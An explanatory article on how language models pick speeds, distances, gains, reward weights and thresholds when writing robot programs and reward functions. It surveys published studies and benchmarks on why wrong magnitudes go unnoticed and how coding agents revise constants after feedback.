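# How language models choose numbers when they write robot code and reward functions

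## The kinds of number a language model writes into robot programs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a request in ordinary language into a working computer program. Since 2022, roboticists have used this ability to control robots. A person gives a command, the model writes a short program, and the robot runs it. The command "Move the cup a bit to the right" does not specify a distance, but a robot arm needs one to move, so the model has to supply it. A constant is a number written directly in the code rather than computed by the program from a measurement.

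### Two routes from a sentence to motion

The model can write a program that moves the robot, or it can describe good behaviour and leave the motion to an algorithm. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate families of methods.

A program of the first sort is policy code. It reads the robot's perception and calls its primitives, which are ready-made functions such as "pick up this object" or "set the speed". Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, set the pattern for this route. Suppose the arm has just moved a cup at 0.2 metres per second and the user now says "move the cup a bit to the right, and faster". A model might write:

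```python
start = get_position("cup")               # from the camera, in metres
goal = start + [0.0, 0.10, 0.0]           # "a bit to the right": 10 cm
set_speed(0.4)                            # "faster": the last move ran at 0.2 m/s
pick("cup")
place("cup", goal)
if distance(get_position("cup"), goal) > 0.02:    # more than 2 cm off: try again
    pick("cup")
    place("cup", goal)
```

The cup's position comes from the camera, while the model supplies the 10 centimetres, the 0.4 metres per second and a 2-centimetre tolerance that the user never mentioned.

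On the other route the model writes a reward function, code that scores each moment of the robot's behaviour. For the same command:

```python
def reward(state):
    goal = state.cup_start + [0.0, 0.10, 0.0]
    place_error = distance(state.cup, goal)
    speed_error = abs(state.cup_speed - 0.4)
    return 10.0 * exp(-place_error / 0.05) + 1.0 * exp(-speed_error / 0.1)
```

The last line adds two reward terms, one for place and one for speed. Each exponential equals 1 when its error is zero and sinks towards 0 as the error grows. The 0.10 and the 0.4 from the policy code turn up again, now as target values, the values that the robot should reach. The 10.0 and 1.0 are weights, which set how much each term counts. The 0.05 and 0.1 are reward temperatures, which set how fast the score falls: an error as large as the temperature leaves about 37% of the term. (The sampling temperature of a language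 model is an unrelated setting.)

An algorithm then looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, it maximises the sum

J = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_H, a_H)

over some number of steps H. Model predictive control does this while the robot is moving. The controller tries out short stretches of motion in a simulation, executes the start of the best one, and plans again from wherever the robot has got to. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, combined such a controller with a language model. Reinforcement learning does the work beforehand. A simulated robot attempts the task a great many times, and the algorithm adjusts a neural network until the actions it chooses collect more reward.

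The choice of algorithm determines how soon the effect of a bad constant is visible. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that models write for the physical world, points out that under predictive control the resulting behaviour appears within the same episode. Eureka, a system that searches for reward functions, has to train a policy with reinforcement learning for every candidate it evaluates, so the effect of a badly chosen weight may appear only after a full training run.

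### Sorting the numbers by role

*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) groups the continuous parameters of a controller into gains, weights and thresholds. Reward functions and simulators add other parameters, and a robot's movements need distances and speeds.

The cup program contains no gain, because the gain is inside the primitives. A gain sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. In the simplest steering controller, the turning rate is the gain times the heading error. With a gain of 2.0, a robot that points 0.5 radians off course turns back at 1 radian per second. With a gain of 0.2, it turns at a tenth of that rate. The cup program also contains no simulator settings, which describe the artificial world in which a robot trains or a planner tries out its motions. These include the length of a time step,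 the friction of the floor and the mass of the cup.

| Role | Example | What fixes the right value | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion parameter | Move 0.10 m at 0.4 m/s | The user's intent, the reach and speed of the arm, the objects in the way | The cup lands in the wrong place or spills |
| Threshold | Try again if more than 0.02 m off | The accuracy of camera and arm, and how exact the user wants the result | Too tight, and the robot redoes good work; too loose, and it accepts a miss |
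| Gain | Turning rate per radian of error | The hardware: mass, motors, delays, and the controller's other gains | Too low, and the robot is sluggish; too high, and it overshoots and shakes |
| Target value | Cup speed of 0.4 m/s in a reward | The user's intent and the robot's body | The robot reaches the wrong state, and reaches it well |
| Weight | 10.0 for place, 1.0 for speed | The other weights and the size of each term | One term drowns the rest |
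| Reward temperature | 0.05 m | The size of the errors the robot will meet | The score hardly changes as the robot improves |
| Simulator setting | Time step, friction | The real robot's physics and the numerical method | The simulation goes wrong, or behaviour learned in it fails on the real robot |

The right value for one weight in the cup reward depends heavily on the other, so neither 10.0 nor 1.0 is wrong by itself. With the weights as written, a cup at rest on its goal scores about 10.0 at each moment, and a cup that the arm carries in circles at 0.4 metres per second, 10 centimetres from the goal, scores about 2.4. If the weights were swapped, the resting cup would score 1.2 and the circling cup 10.1, and a learning algorithm would produce a robot that never puts the cup down.

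Reward temperatures depend on the distances in the task. The cup starts 0.10 metres from its goal. With a temperature of 0.05, the place term (before weighting) starts at 0.14, so it can rise a lot as the cup gets closer. With a temperature of 5, it starts at 0.98, so moving the cup closer barely raises it. With a temperature of 0.001, it is almost zero until the cup is within a few millimetres of the goal, so it gives the algorithm almost no indication of which way to move the cup.

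### Where the right value comes from

Some numbers depend on what the user meant, and words like "a bit" carry little numerical information. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured how Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, turns vague words of intensity into numeric actions. The model kept the coarse order of the words but lost the finer distinctions. When the prompt included the current settings, they influenced the number more than the choice of word did. The study tested only one model in one environment, but a robot user who chooses "slightly" over "somewhat" probably can't count on getting a different distance.

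Other numbers depend on the machine. *MEMENTO* (2026), a system that evolves robot programs in simulation, had to change several constants before its program could run on a real Franka arm. The offset that sets how deep the gripper goes for a grasp rose from 0.002 to 0.045 metres. The task was the same, so a model that reads only the task description could not work out the new value.

The correct value for a number can also depend on the scene, so a value that works in one scene may fail when the scene changes. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a suction gripper that moves boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program used a release offset suited to a 100 mm box when it placed a 200 mm box. The code was valid and the arm could reach every target, but at release the tool's reference point was inside the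 larger box, and the suction cup did not let go.

The right simulator settings depend on the physics and on the method of calculation. In an example from outside robotics, *LLM Benchmarking with LLaMA2* (2025) reports simulation code in which LLaMA 2, a model from 2023, set a time step of 0.1 where the corrected program uses 0.0001. Poor settings matter more in robotics, because a policy trained in a simulator still depends on the simulator's assumptions when it runs on a real robot. Li and colleagues report such a case from DrEureka, in which a language model also chooses the ranges over which the simulator varies friction and other properties during training (domain randomization). Without the guidance on physical ranges that DrEureka normally derives from an initial policy, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to jerky or unsafe motion on the real four-legged robot.

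### Four kinds of fault

People tend to call all of these "wrong numbers", which hides differences that matter for finding them.

An *invalid* value is one that the called function rejects. If the model writes 10.0 where 0.10 belongs, the arm's planner receives a goal ten metres away and raises an error. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) lists similar errors in robot policy code, such as objects out of reach and paths that leave the workspace. An error like this makes the attempt fail, but the error message usually points to the problem.

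An *implausible* value is one that the function accepts but that conflicts with physics or common sense. A speed of 1.5 metres per second may be within the arm's limits but still spill a full cup over the table. The time step of 0.1 also belongs in this category because the program accepted it.

An *arbitrary* value is one that the model's input does not determine. Ten centimetres for "a bit" is arbitrary, and so is a weight of 10.0. An arbitrary value is not necessarily bad. In the first example, 8 or 12 centimetres would serve the user about as well as 10. The danger is that someone who later reads 0.10 in the code cannot tell whether it was measured or guessed.

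A *hallucinated* value misstates a fact about the robot or the scene. The term comes from work on ordinary software. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes a code error, which is a bug in a program that refers to real things, from a code hallucination, in which the model introduces something that does not exist or cannot hold. The paper's practical test is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it is grounded in. Its benchmark deals mostly with invented software packages and impossible algorithms, so applying the test to robot constants is an extension, but the test works there too. If a program sets the table height to 0.75 metres and the table is 0.68 metres high, debugging cannot supply the correct value because someone has to measure the table.

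In a clear case from *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), a language model planning for a team of robots received a corrupted coordinate. With no safeguard to stop it, the model estimated a position from the surrounding text and sent the rover there. The release offset for the boxes also fits the definition, even though it had been correct for one box before it was used for the next.

One constant can have two of these faults at once. For example, a guessed speed can be both arbitrary and implausible. The categories are kept separate because each fault requires different evidence to detect. Running the call is enough to find an invalid value. Finding an implausible value requires some knowledge of physics, finding an arbitrary one requires checking the prompt, and finding a hallucinated one requires a measurement.

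### Why wrong magnitudes stay silent

Many programming mistakes stop the program. In Python, a misspelled variable name halts the interpreter at that line with an error message, and a missing required argument makes the call fail. The interpreter can detect these mistakes because it has a record of which names exist and which arguments each function takes, but it has no record of how fast a cup should travel. It treats 0.4 and 4.0 as numbers of the same type and accepts either one unless the engineer who wrote `set_speed` also wrote a limit.

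Even logical errors often don't stop a program from running. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sorts the failures of model-written formal specifications into "non-runnable wrong" and "runnable wrong". On the first attempt, 39.1% of the failures on constraint problems ran through to a result, as did all of the failures on planning problems. Li and colleagues cite a similar gap in ViLaIn, which writes planning problems for robots. At least 99% of its output was syntactically correct, but in the hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a validator accepted. A wrong magnitude should be even harder to notice, because replacing one number with another doesn't change the program's structure.

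*RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, planting known faults in a simulated robot's navigation software and then running 21 test missions. One fault cuts the heading gain tenfold, from 2.0 to 0.2. The code still compiles, and the robot fails only 6 missions, probably because a weak correction, repeated often enough, still brings it back to its route. Another fault deletes a cap on the speed command. With the correct gain, the robot passes every mission without the cap, but with both faults it fails 16. The cap matters only when the robot turns slowly, so testing its removal alone does not reveal the fault.

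A generator produces the faults in RoboDx, so the results are evidence of how well a model finds a bad gain, but not of how often it writes one. On tasks with two planted faults, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always got the robot to pass all the hidden checks, yet its successful repairs left 32 of the planted faults in the code. Of these, 18 were configuration constants whose correct value the documentation did not state. It is hard to blame the model for leaving those 18, because no test failed and it had no documented value to compare them with.

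Reward functions make the problem worse, because a reward with bad numbers can still be maximized. With the swapped weights from the cup example, training would run normally and the score would climb, but the finished robot would carry the cup in circles at exactly 0.4 metres per second. The mistake would not show in the score, so someone would have to watch the robot or write a fitness function, a separate measure of whether the task succeeded. In this case, the fitness function would check whether the cup stands 10 centimetres to the right of where it started.

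## How policy code gets its speeds, distances and gains

In policy code, a number goes almost straight to the motors, so a reader can often trace where it came from. *Code as Policies* is still the best place to trace these numbers, because Liang and colleagues printed their prompts alongside the resulting programs. They used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, in 2022. Talwar, Nijs and colleagues call the models of that year weak programmers in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026). Today's coding agents can run a program and revise it, but they still write the first draft, including its constants, in much the same way.

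### From the prompt to the arm

An engineer starts by writing a prompt, which has two parts. The hints are mostly import lines that list the available robot functions. The examples are pairs: a command in the form of a comment, then code that carries it out. Here is a shortened prompt for an arm that moves blocks and bowls on a table, with explanatory notes on the right:

```python
from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second     # HINT: the robot's functions

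# move the purple bowl toward the left.              EXAMPLE: a command
target_pos = get_pos('purple bowl') + [-0.3, 0]    # EXAMPLE: its code
put_first_on_second('purple bowl', target_pos)

# move the red block a bit to the right.             NEW: the user's command
```

Codex then continues the text. It predicts one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each prediction depends on everything before it. The continuation was:

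```python
target_pos = get_pos('red block') + [0.1, 0]       # the new constant is 0.1
put_first_on_second('red block', target_pos)
```

When the program runs, `get_pos` looks up where the block is. The 0.1 arose earlier, as a few probable characters after an opening bracket. At no point does anything check how far the arm can reach or ask the user what "a bit" means. Python then executes the program. (Liang and colleagues ran a safety check first, but it looks for forbidden commands and ignores the numbers.)

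Codex also ran at a sampling temperature of 0, so it always took the most probable token. The same prompt therefore gives the same number every time, and repeating the command doesn't show whether 0.1 was much more probable than 0.15 or only slightly more.

The robot's functions determine which constants the model can write. `put_first_on_second` lowers the gripper until it detects contact, so the program never has to state a height, and the function has no argument for speed. An engineer set those numbers inside the function. Liang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since only a handful of parameters can be adjustable before the prompt becomes overloaded.

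### Copied, scaled or supplied from training

The paper's examples show several routes by which a number can reach the program.

| Command | Relevant number in the prompt | Constant that Codex wrote | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block "toward the right" | −0.3 for "toward the left" | 0.3 | Copied, with the sign reversed |
| Move a block "a bit to the right" | −0.3 for "toward the left" | 0.1 | Scaled from 0.3, or a habitual value from training |
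| Move a block right "5cm at a time" | 5 cm, in the command itself | 0.05 | Converted from the user's number |
| Do it again "but faster" | A speed of 0.1 in the previous program | 0.2 | Scaled from 0.1 |
| Keep a pole upright with a PD controller | None | Gains of 1 and 1 | Supplied from training |

The 0.3 is the clearest case of copying. The prompt contained a single displacement, and Codex kept its size but reversed its direction. Nobody had worked out that 30 centimetres suited the new block. This hardly mattered here because the program repeats the move in a loop until another block is leftmost. In a program without such a loop, the engineer's arbitrary choice would determine where the block ends up. Anyone who writes a prompt example is therefore also choosing constants for later programs, perhaps without realising it.

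Codex can copy a number and then scale it. In the velocity example, the prompt contains one command, to move backwards on seeing an orange, and the code for it uses a speed of 0.1. When the user asks the robot to move rightwards until it sees an apple, Codex reuses the 0.1. The user then asks for the same again, but faster, to the left and with a banana, and Codex doubles the speed to 0.2. Codex can interpret "again" only if the earlier command and its program are still in the prompt, and Liang and colleagues describe sessions that append each exchange for this purpose. If each further "faster" also doubled the speed, three more would raise it to 1.6.

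In the 5-centimetre case, the user specified the distance, but the prompt doesn't state a unit for positions. Codex wrote 0.05, so it must have treated positions as metres, a common robotics convention it learned in training.

"A bit" is harder to classify. Liang and colleagues present the 0.1 as a change that the words "a bit" made to the movement, which would make it a scaled version of 0.3. *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, a 2022 article in Last Week in AI by Jacky Liang, the paper's first author, gives this some support. In its version of the example, the prompt shows a movement of 10 centimetres and the output for "a little bit" is 5. The output seems to fall when the number in the prompt falls.

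But the paper also has a program that uses a different set of robot functions to move a drinks can "a bit to the right", and the displacement is again 0.1. That looks more like a stock value. Ten centimetres is a round number and a plausible small distance on a table, so Codex might have written it whatever the prompt contained. Because the commands and functions differ between these examples, comparing them can't establish whether the prompt supplied the number. A reader who finds 0.1 in a program may be unable to tell its source even with the whole prompt at hand.

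### Two gains of 1

Controller gains are the purest case of numbers from training. Liang and colleagues asked Codex to balance a pole on a cart, a standard toy problem in which the controller can only push the cart left or right. They gave it a function name that mentions PD control, the names of the inputs and a note on the expected output. A PD (proportional-derivative) controller reacts to the error and to how quickly the error is changing. For a pole with tilt θ and rate of tilt θ̇, it computes

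u = kp · θ + kd · θ̇

where kp and kd are the gains. Codex wrote this formula correctly and set kp = 1 and kd = 1. The controller balanced the pole, provided that it started close to upright.

Programmers write ones as placeholders before tuning, and training data presumably contains many of them. Liang and colleagues say that the default gains work because the environment is relatively simple. The code shows that it is forgiving partly because the function uses only the sign of u. It returns 0 (push left) if u is negative and 1 (push right) otherwise. Multiplying both gains by 100 doesn't change the sign of u, so only the ratio kd/kp matters, and gains of 100 and 100 would produce exactly the same behaviour.

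Codex's ratio is 1 second, and its effect is easy to work out. The controller switches direction where u = 0, which is where θ̇ = −(kp/kd) · θ. If the pushes are strong enough to hold the pole on that line, the tilt shrinks as

θ(t) = θ(0) · exp(−t · kp/kd)

and falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1 second. That is a reasonable pace for a pole on a cart. A ratio of 10 seconds would make the recovery very slow.

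On most robots the size of u does matter, because u is a force, a torque or a speed. For example, a 2-kilogram robot forearm stretched out horizontally, with its centre of mass 0.3 metres from the elbow, needs a torque of about 2 × 9.8 × 0.3 = 5.9 newton-metres to hold it up. With kp = 1 newton-metre per radian and no separate compensation for gravity, the arm would drop, because the controller would produce that torque only at an error of 5.9 radians, nearly a full turn.

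The paper's other controller avoids the problem because the model doesn't set its gains. The controller uses joint torques to steer the end of an arm towards a goal, and it takes the gains as inputs, so whoever calls the function must choose them. Liang and colleagues expected that harder control tasks would require someone to tune the gains by running the controller and watching the result, which their method could not do. Coding agents now can, at least in principle, because they see what happened when the code ran.

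### What "behavioral commonsense" rests on

Liang and colleagues describe the choice of 0.2 for "faster" as "behavioral commonsense", meaning that the model picks a precise value for a vague word based on context. Their examples partly support this, since the new speed is higher than the old one and "a bit" gives a smaller displacement than the example without it. But any speed above 0.1 counts as faster, and a sensible choice would also depend on the room, the load and the people nearby, which Codex had no information about.

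The paper's benchmarks test skills other than choosing a number when the instruction doesn't determine one. RoboCodeGen has 37 robotics-themed programming problems, and the best configuration solved 95% of them. One problem asks for a PD controller, but the function takes the gains as arguments, so the model doesn't have to choose them. Another set of questions asks for positions, such as three evenly spaced points between two bowls, and counts an answer as right if it is within 1 centimetre. Codex's programs got all 23 right. Those answers follow from the measurements by geometry, unlike the distance meant by "a bit to the right".

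Only one of the simulated table-top tasks contains a word for magnitude. The robot must place a block "a little" or "a lot" to one side of a bowl, and the evaluation used "a lot", which was barred from the prompt. Codex's programs succeeded in 38% of 50 trials, their lowest score on any task in the study, compared with 90% for arranging blocks in a line under the same conditions. Poor choices of distance may not have caused the failures, because the trials also used new directions and colours. The score records only whether the task succeeded, so it doesn't distinguish a block moved too far from one moved the wrong way.

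Liang and colleagues demonstrated a wide range of commands on the real robots, including "make the square bigger" and "draw a smaller pyramid a little bit to the left", but did not score them. They say that open-ended tasks are difficult to evaluate, that they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct, and that the method assumes every instruction is feasible.

So the claim of common sense is an interpretation of a few well-chosen examples, not something the study measured. It may well be right for coarse distinctions, and newer models are probably better at them than Codex was.

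### Changing the number in the example

An experiment could separate copying, scaling and habit by keeping the command "a bit to the right" fixed, replacing the 0.3 in the prompt with 0.15, 0.6 and 1.2, and recording what the model writes. If the answer stays at 0.1, the value comes from training. If it moves to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4, the model is scaling. This would take little effort, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done it for robot code. The nearest evidence comes from other settings.

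In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how models use the documentation of ordinary Python libraries. In one experiment, the documentation for each function contained an example that did not match the task. Four of the five models did better when the researchers deleted the example. The smallest of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, went from solving 66% of tasks to 78%. In the failures the researchers examined, models often missed the difference between the example and the task and copied the wrong usage. The fifth model, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly better with the example, and in its reasoning it adapted the example to the task.

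One of their cases is close to the robot problem. The example called a function with a step size of 1 and the option "VALID", but the task needed a step size of 2 and the option "SAME". Qwen2.5-Coder-32B changed the step size correctly but copied "VALID" from the example. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, it got both right. The prompt included the expected output, so the model could have noticed its mistake. A robot user who says "a bit" gives the model nothing to check a copied distance against, so the tendency to copy should be at least as strong there, and the copying much harder to see.

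Psychologists use the term anchoring for a related effect, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even if the number is irrelevant. Language models do this too. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive anchoring effects in six open models, with large differences between them. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy, but nothing removed it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence were easier to anchor, even when their answers were accurate. Constants such as how far "a bit" is are probably among the easier ones to anchor, because they have no correct value for a model to be confident about. However, this research concerns estimates and judgements, and none of it measured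 robot code.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* did vary a number in the prompt, but the number was a system's current setting, not a worked example. The model had to raise the share of working time that a team spends on innovation. When the share started at 0% or 5%, strong words such as "drastically" led to a result about 40 percentage points higher than weak words did. When it started at 75%, all ten words gave 80%. If robot speeds behave similarly, "slightly faster" and "drastically faster" would produce different speeds when the robot is slow but the same speed when it is already near its limit. When the prompt asked for an exact number, the model used it unchanged, as Codex did with the 5 centimetres.

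*TempoBridge* (2026) measured the effect of such words on a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a command into motion without writing code. The median speed of the tool was higher for steps with the word "quickly" than for steps with "slowly" in all three tasks, and swapping the two words reversed which steps were faster. The effect would be even easier to measure in policy code, since the speed is written in the program.

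### Documentation, defaults and names

Examples are a poor way to convey a limit. *How to Prompt Your Robot*, written in 2023 with models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, illustrates this with a robot that must not exceed 1 metre per second. The limit applies to the total speed,

√(vx² + vy² + vz²) ≤ 1

so a command with vx = 0.8 and vy = 0.8 breaks it, at 1.13 metres per second, although each number is below 1. A model that sees only examples of safe velocities would need many of them to infer the rule. One sentence in the prompt states it outright.

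The prompts in that paper also state that positions are in metres, which way each axis points and that the gripper opens to 15 centimetres. With this documentation the model has fewer numbers to guess, but it still has to guess some. The program for opening a drawer sets the gripper's opening from the measured width of the knob plus a margin of 0.03 metres. The arm then pulls by 0.25 metres, a constant that isn't based on any measurement of the drawer. GPT-4's programs opened a top drawer with a handle in 71% of trials and a middle drawer with a knob in 50%, but the paper doesn't trace the failures to particular numbers. The paper also compares prompts, and combining instructions with examples worked better than either alone in most cases. However, that comparison used sorting tasks in which the program names an object and a bin, so the model had no distances to choose.

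Tests on general software suggest which parts of the documentation matter. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on library functions that had changed since the models were trained. Adding structured documentation to the prompt raised the share of programs that ran by 57%, compared with providing only a description of the change. Among programs that adopted the change but failed to run, 42.6% of the failures came from wrong parameters or invented behaviour. However, a robot program can run even when its constants are wrong.

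Chen and colleagues deleted one part of the documentation at a time. Removing the code examples did by far the most damage, while removing the parameter lists, which contain types and default values, made almost no difference. The researchers had built each task from the example in the documentation, so the model could find the right values there and had little need of the list. In a further test, the models received a description of the task in words, and removing the parameter lists lowered the average success rate from 43% to 39%, partly because the search step found the right page less often. Defaults probably matter more when no example fits the task, which is the usual situation for a robot in a new scene.

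The most detailed recent account from robotics comes from Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield (2026), in *cuRoboV2*, a software library that plans collision-free motion for robot arms and humanoids. In the first version, settings were in separate configuration files that the program loaded as it ran. The coding assistant could not discover from the source code which settings existed. The developers replaced the files with typed settings, which are objects in the code that list each parameter with its type and a documented default. A programmer, or a model, can now write `IKSolverCfg.create(num_seeds=32)` and look up what `num_seeds` is. (It sets how many starting guesses the solver tries when it searches for joint angles that put the gripper in the right place.)

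A model that can see an argument's default value can leave the argument out, and the program then uses the value the library's developers chose. If the model can't see a default, it has to produce a number from training or copy one from nearby code. Specifying the argument's type also rules out some errors, such as text in place of a number, but not a wrong magnitude.

Sundaralingam and colleagues report that the assistant wrote between 6% and 18% of new code in the early phases and 73% in a later one. They made other changes in between, including shorter files, clearer names and about fifteen times as many tests, and they switched from Claude Sonnet to the more capable Claude Opus just before the sharpest rise. The early phases were also mostly reorganisation, while the later ones consisted of new modules. We therefore can't tell from the 73% how much the typed settings helped. The figure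 also counts lines of code and doesn't measure whether the constants in them were good.

Names can supply some of the same information as documentation. They can indicate what kind of number is needed, though not necessarily its value. Liang and colleagues found that Codex treated the gains of their arm controller as matrices only after they added `_mat` to the names. They also had to add `_x` to show that the gains applied to the end of the arm and not to its joints. In the pole example, the program worked only when the function's name mentioned PD control. By the same logic, a parameter called `speed_m_per_s` should produce fewer wrong magnitudes than one called `speed`, though neither study tested this.

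Talwar and colleagues sort constants by how long they stay true. Their system lets Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single workstation, control a real arm that stacks cups, fits blocks into holes and threads rings onto a rod. In the prompt, they tell the model to trust the documented constants of the workspace, such as the table height and camera offset, and to remeasure any number that came from an object. Written guides explain each basic task with one object. They list the grasp heights, contact forces and colour thresholds that worked, include how the researchers obtained them and mark them as valid for that object only.

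The function that finds objects by colour has no default thresholds, so the program must supply them. According to the guides, the model should measure them on the live camera image. Leaving out the default is useful because any fixed value would be wrong for most objects. A documented default suits a setting like `num_seeds`, where one value works for many tasks.

The arm completed 30 of 45 trials without human intervention, on objects and task variations that the guides did not cover. Talwar and colleagues credit part of this to the model reusing the documented procedures and taking new measurements where necessary, but they ran no comparison without the rule, so it is unknown how much the rule helped. New measurements can also be wrong. In one trial the model looked at the rings from an oblique angle, measured the pink one as larger than the white one and built the tower in the wrong order.

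## How coding agents revise constants after a run

Codex wrote each robot program in one pass, so a poor constant stayed in it. A coding agent writes a program, runs it in simulation or on the robot, reads the feedback and revises the program. This loop has largely replaced one-pass generation, and the constants in a first draft are now often starting values. Whether the agent corrects them in a later round depends on what the feedback contains.

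### From one program to the next

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test environment around the loop. In each round, a model receives an observation of the scene and writes a Python program, which runs to its end and may call camera and arm functions many times. The program's printed output and any error messages go into the prompt for the next round. The scene is not reset between rounds, so if the first program knocks a can over, the second has to pick up a can that is lying on its side.

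An interrupted movement can also change the scene. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,045 robot actions in *CodeActionBench* that stopped before completion. In 2,783 of them, simulated time had already passed, so the arm might have pushed something. Their interface therefore returns both the requested position and the one the arm reached, and they instruct the model in the prompt to trust the measured one.

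Extra rounds of feedback take time. When Gemini 3 Pro stacked one cube on another in Fu and colleagues' simulator, an average trial took 20 seconds with a single program, 61 seconds with several rounds of text feedback, and 114 seconds when a second model also described the camera images.

### Which faults the feedback reveals

Suppose a program sends the gripper to a 5-centimetre block but stops it 4 centimetres too high. The planner accepts the target because the arm can reach it. The fingers then close on air, and the measured gap between them is zero instead of the block's 5 centimetres. The model can use this reading to detect the missed grasp, and a picture of the fingers above the block to identify the height as the number to change.

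Suppose the grasp works and the arm carries the block at 0.4 metres per second, although the user would have wanted 0.2. The block arrives and every check passes. Nothing in the feedback concerns the speed, so the 0.4 stays in the program.

| Feedback | A numeric fault that it can show | A fault that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or refusal by the planner | A target ten metres away | Any wrong value that the arm can reach |
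| Requested position next to the position reached | A height that presses the fingers into the table | A height that leaves the fingers in free air |
| Finger gap and contact | A grasp that closed on nothing | Which offset was wrong, and in which direction |
| Camera image, or a description of it | The direction of a miss | An error of a few millimetres |
| Values that the program prints | A grasp point far from the object | Anything that the program does not print |
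| A person's comment | A speed or distance that the person dislikes | The size of the correction, unless the person states it |
| Success or failure of the task | A value bad enough to spoil the result | Which value was to blame |

A planner's model of the world limits which faults it can detect. The planner in CodeActionBench checks whether the robot would hit itself, but its model leaves out the table and the objects. The planner can therefore accept a target height below the tabletop, and the fault appears only when the arm pushes against the table and stalls.

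Python errors are rare, at least with the best models. GPT-6 Astra submitted 2,167 programs in that benchmark, and only 10 ended in an error. It failed 20 of 75 attempts, so at least half of those failures happened without a Python error.

The studies by Fu and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues provide little evidence about speed, because their agents' motion functions take a target but no speed.

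### Low-level functions need more constants

With a high-level primitive, a program gets a grasp for the cube, moves there and closes the gripper. A typical example from Fu and colleagues has one adjustable distance, a 10-centimetre approach. With low-level primitives, the model's code has to find the cube's pixels, turn them into points in space, choose among candidate grasps and request joint angles. One of these programs sets a home position for the arm, a 10-centimetre hover height, a 25-centimetre lift and a 15-centimetre threshold above which the cube counts as lifted.

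The researchers compared 12 models, released up to the end of 2025, on seven simulated tasks with 100 trials per task and setting. They removed exact object positions, then the high-level primitives and finally the usage examples, and average success fell each time. Only part of the drop came from programs that failed to run. The rest came from programs that ran but did the wrong thing.

No model matched the human scripts' 88.5% success rate in a single pass. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had not revised their constants after a run, while seven of the paper's authors had debugged the human scripts and their constants through trial and error. This took two to three weeks on the hardest tasks.

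Several rounds of text feedback improved success for most models. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone, while adding a second model's description of what had changed in the images gave the best results. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level primitives, several rounds of feedback and these descriptions than it had in one pass with high-level primitives.

CaP-Agent0, the full system, also has a library of reusable functions and merges nine candidate programs from three models into one. It averaged 68.3% over the seven tasks:

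| Task | Successes in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Wipe up a spill | 100 |
| Stack two cubes | 98 |
| Lift a cube | 97 |
| Take a stack apart and rebuild it | 89 |
| Lift an object with two arms | 74 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 0 |

The zero score on the peg task probably reflects a limit of revising code between runs. Fu and colleagues describe such programs as brittle in tasks like insertion and pouring, which need continuous correction while the robot is in contact with something. A better offset in the next program can't provide that correction during the run.

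The clearest published comparison between one pass and the full system comes from two household tasks in another simulator, with 25 trials each. Success rose from 24% to 56% for picking up a radio and from 32% to 72% for a soda can. But the full system could also move to a better view and look for a new grasp after knocking the can over. Both actions rely on new measurements, and the program's constants may not have changed at all. The study reports task success without separating failures caused by a wrong number from those caused by a missing step or a misidentified object.

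Some of these findings may already be dated. *RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 51 robot-engineering tasks. In one group of tasks, it gave them ready-made models for finding and grasping objects, and then exact object positions. Most of the tested models improved, but GPT-6 Astra did well with only the basic functions and gained little. It also leads CodeActionBench, where agents work from raw camera images without a second model to describe them.

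### Measuring a distance before using it

CodeActionBench comes closest to forbidding guessed constants. Its prompt includes the rule "any metric value you use must come from your own tool evidence". The agent controls two simulated arms and has colour cameras, but no depth sensor or list of object positions, so it has to work out values such as the height of a pot handle.

To find where something is, the agent can move a wrist camera by a known amount, pick out the same point in both pictures and calculate where the two lines of sight meet. It can also lower the gripper until a finger touches something and use the finger's position. A third method is to estimate an object's distance from its usual size and how large it looks. The usual size is still a number from training, and the estimate is always coarse, according to the prompt.

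GPT-6 Astra used the two-picture method in all 75 of its attempts. Claude Opus 5 used it in only 10 under the benchmark's standard software, but probed by touch in 71. Astra succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and Opus in 49.3%. We can't attribute the gap to the measuring method, because the models also differ in other ways.

The benchmark has 25 tasks, including hanging a mug on a rack, opening a microwave and pouring balls from one bin into another. Lyu and colleagues ran each of nine combinations of model and software three times per task. Of the 675 attempts, 184 succeeded, and the weakest combination had a success rate of 2.7%.

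They also sorted the 491 failures by how far the robot got. In 280, there was no confirmed arrival at the place where the next step had to happen. In 77, the robot did not gain or keep confirmed control of the object. In another 122, it reached the right place but did not produce the required result, or lost it again. (Six failed only on the final state of the gripper, and six remained unclear.)

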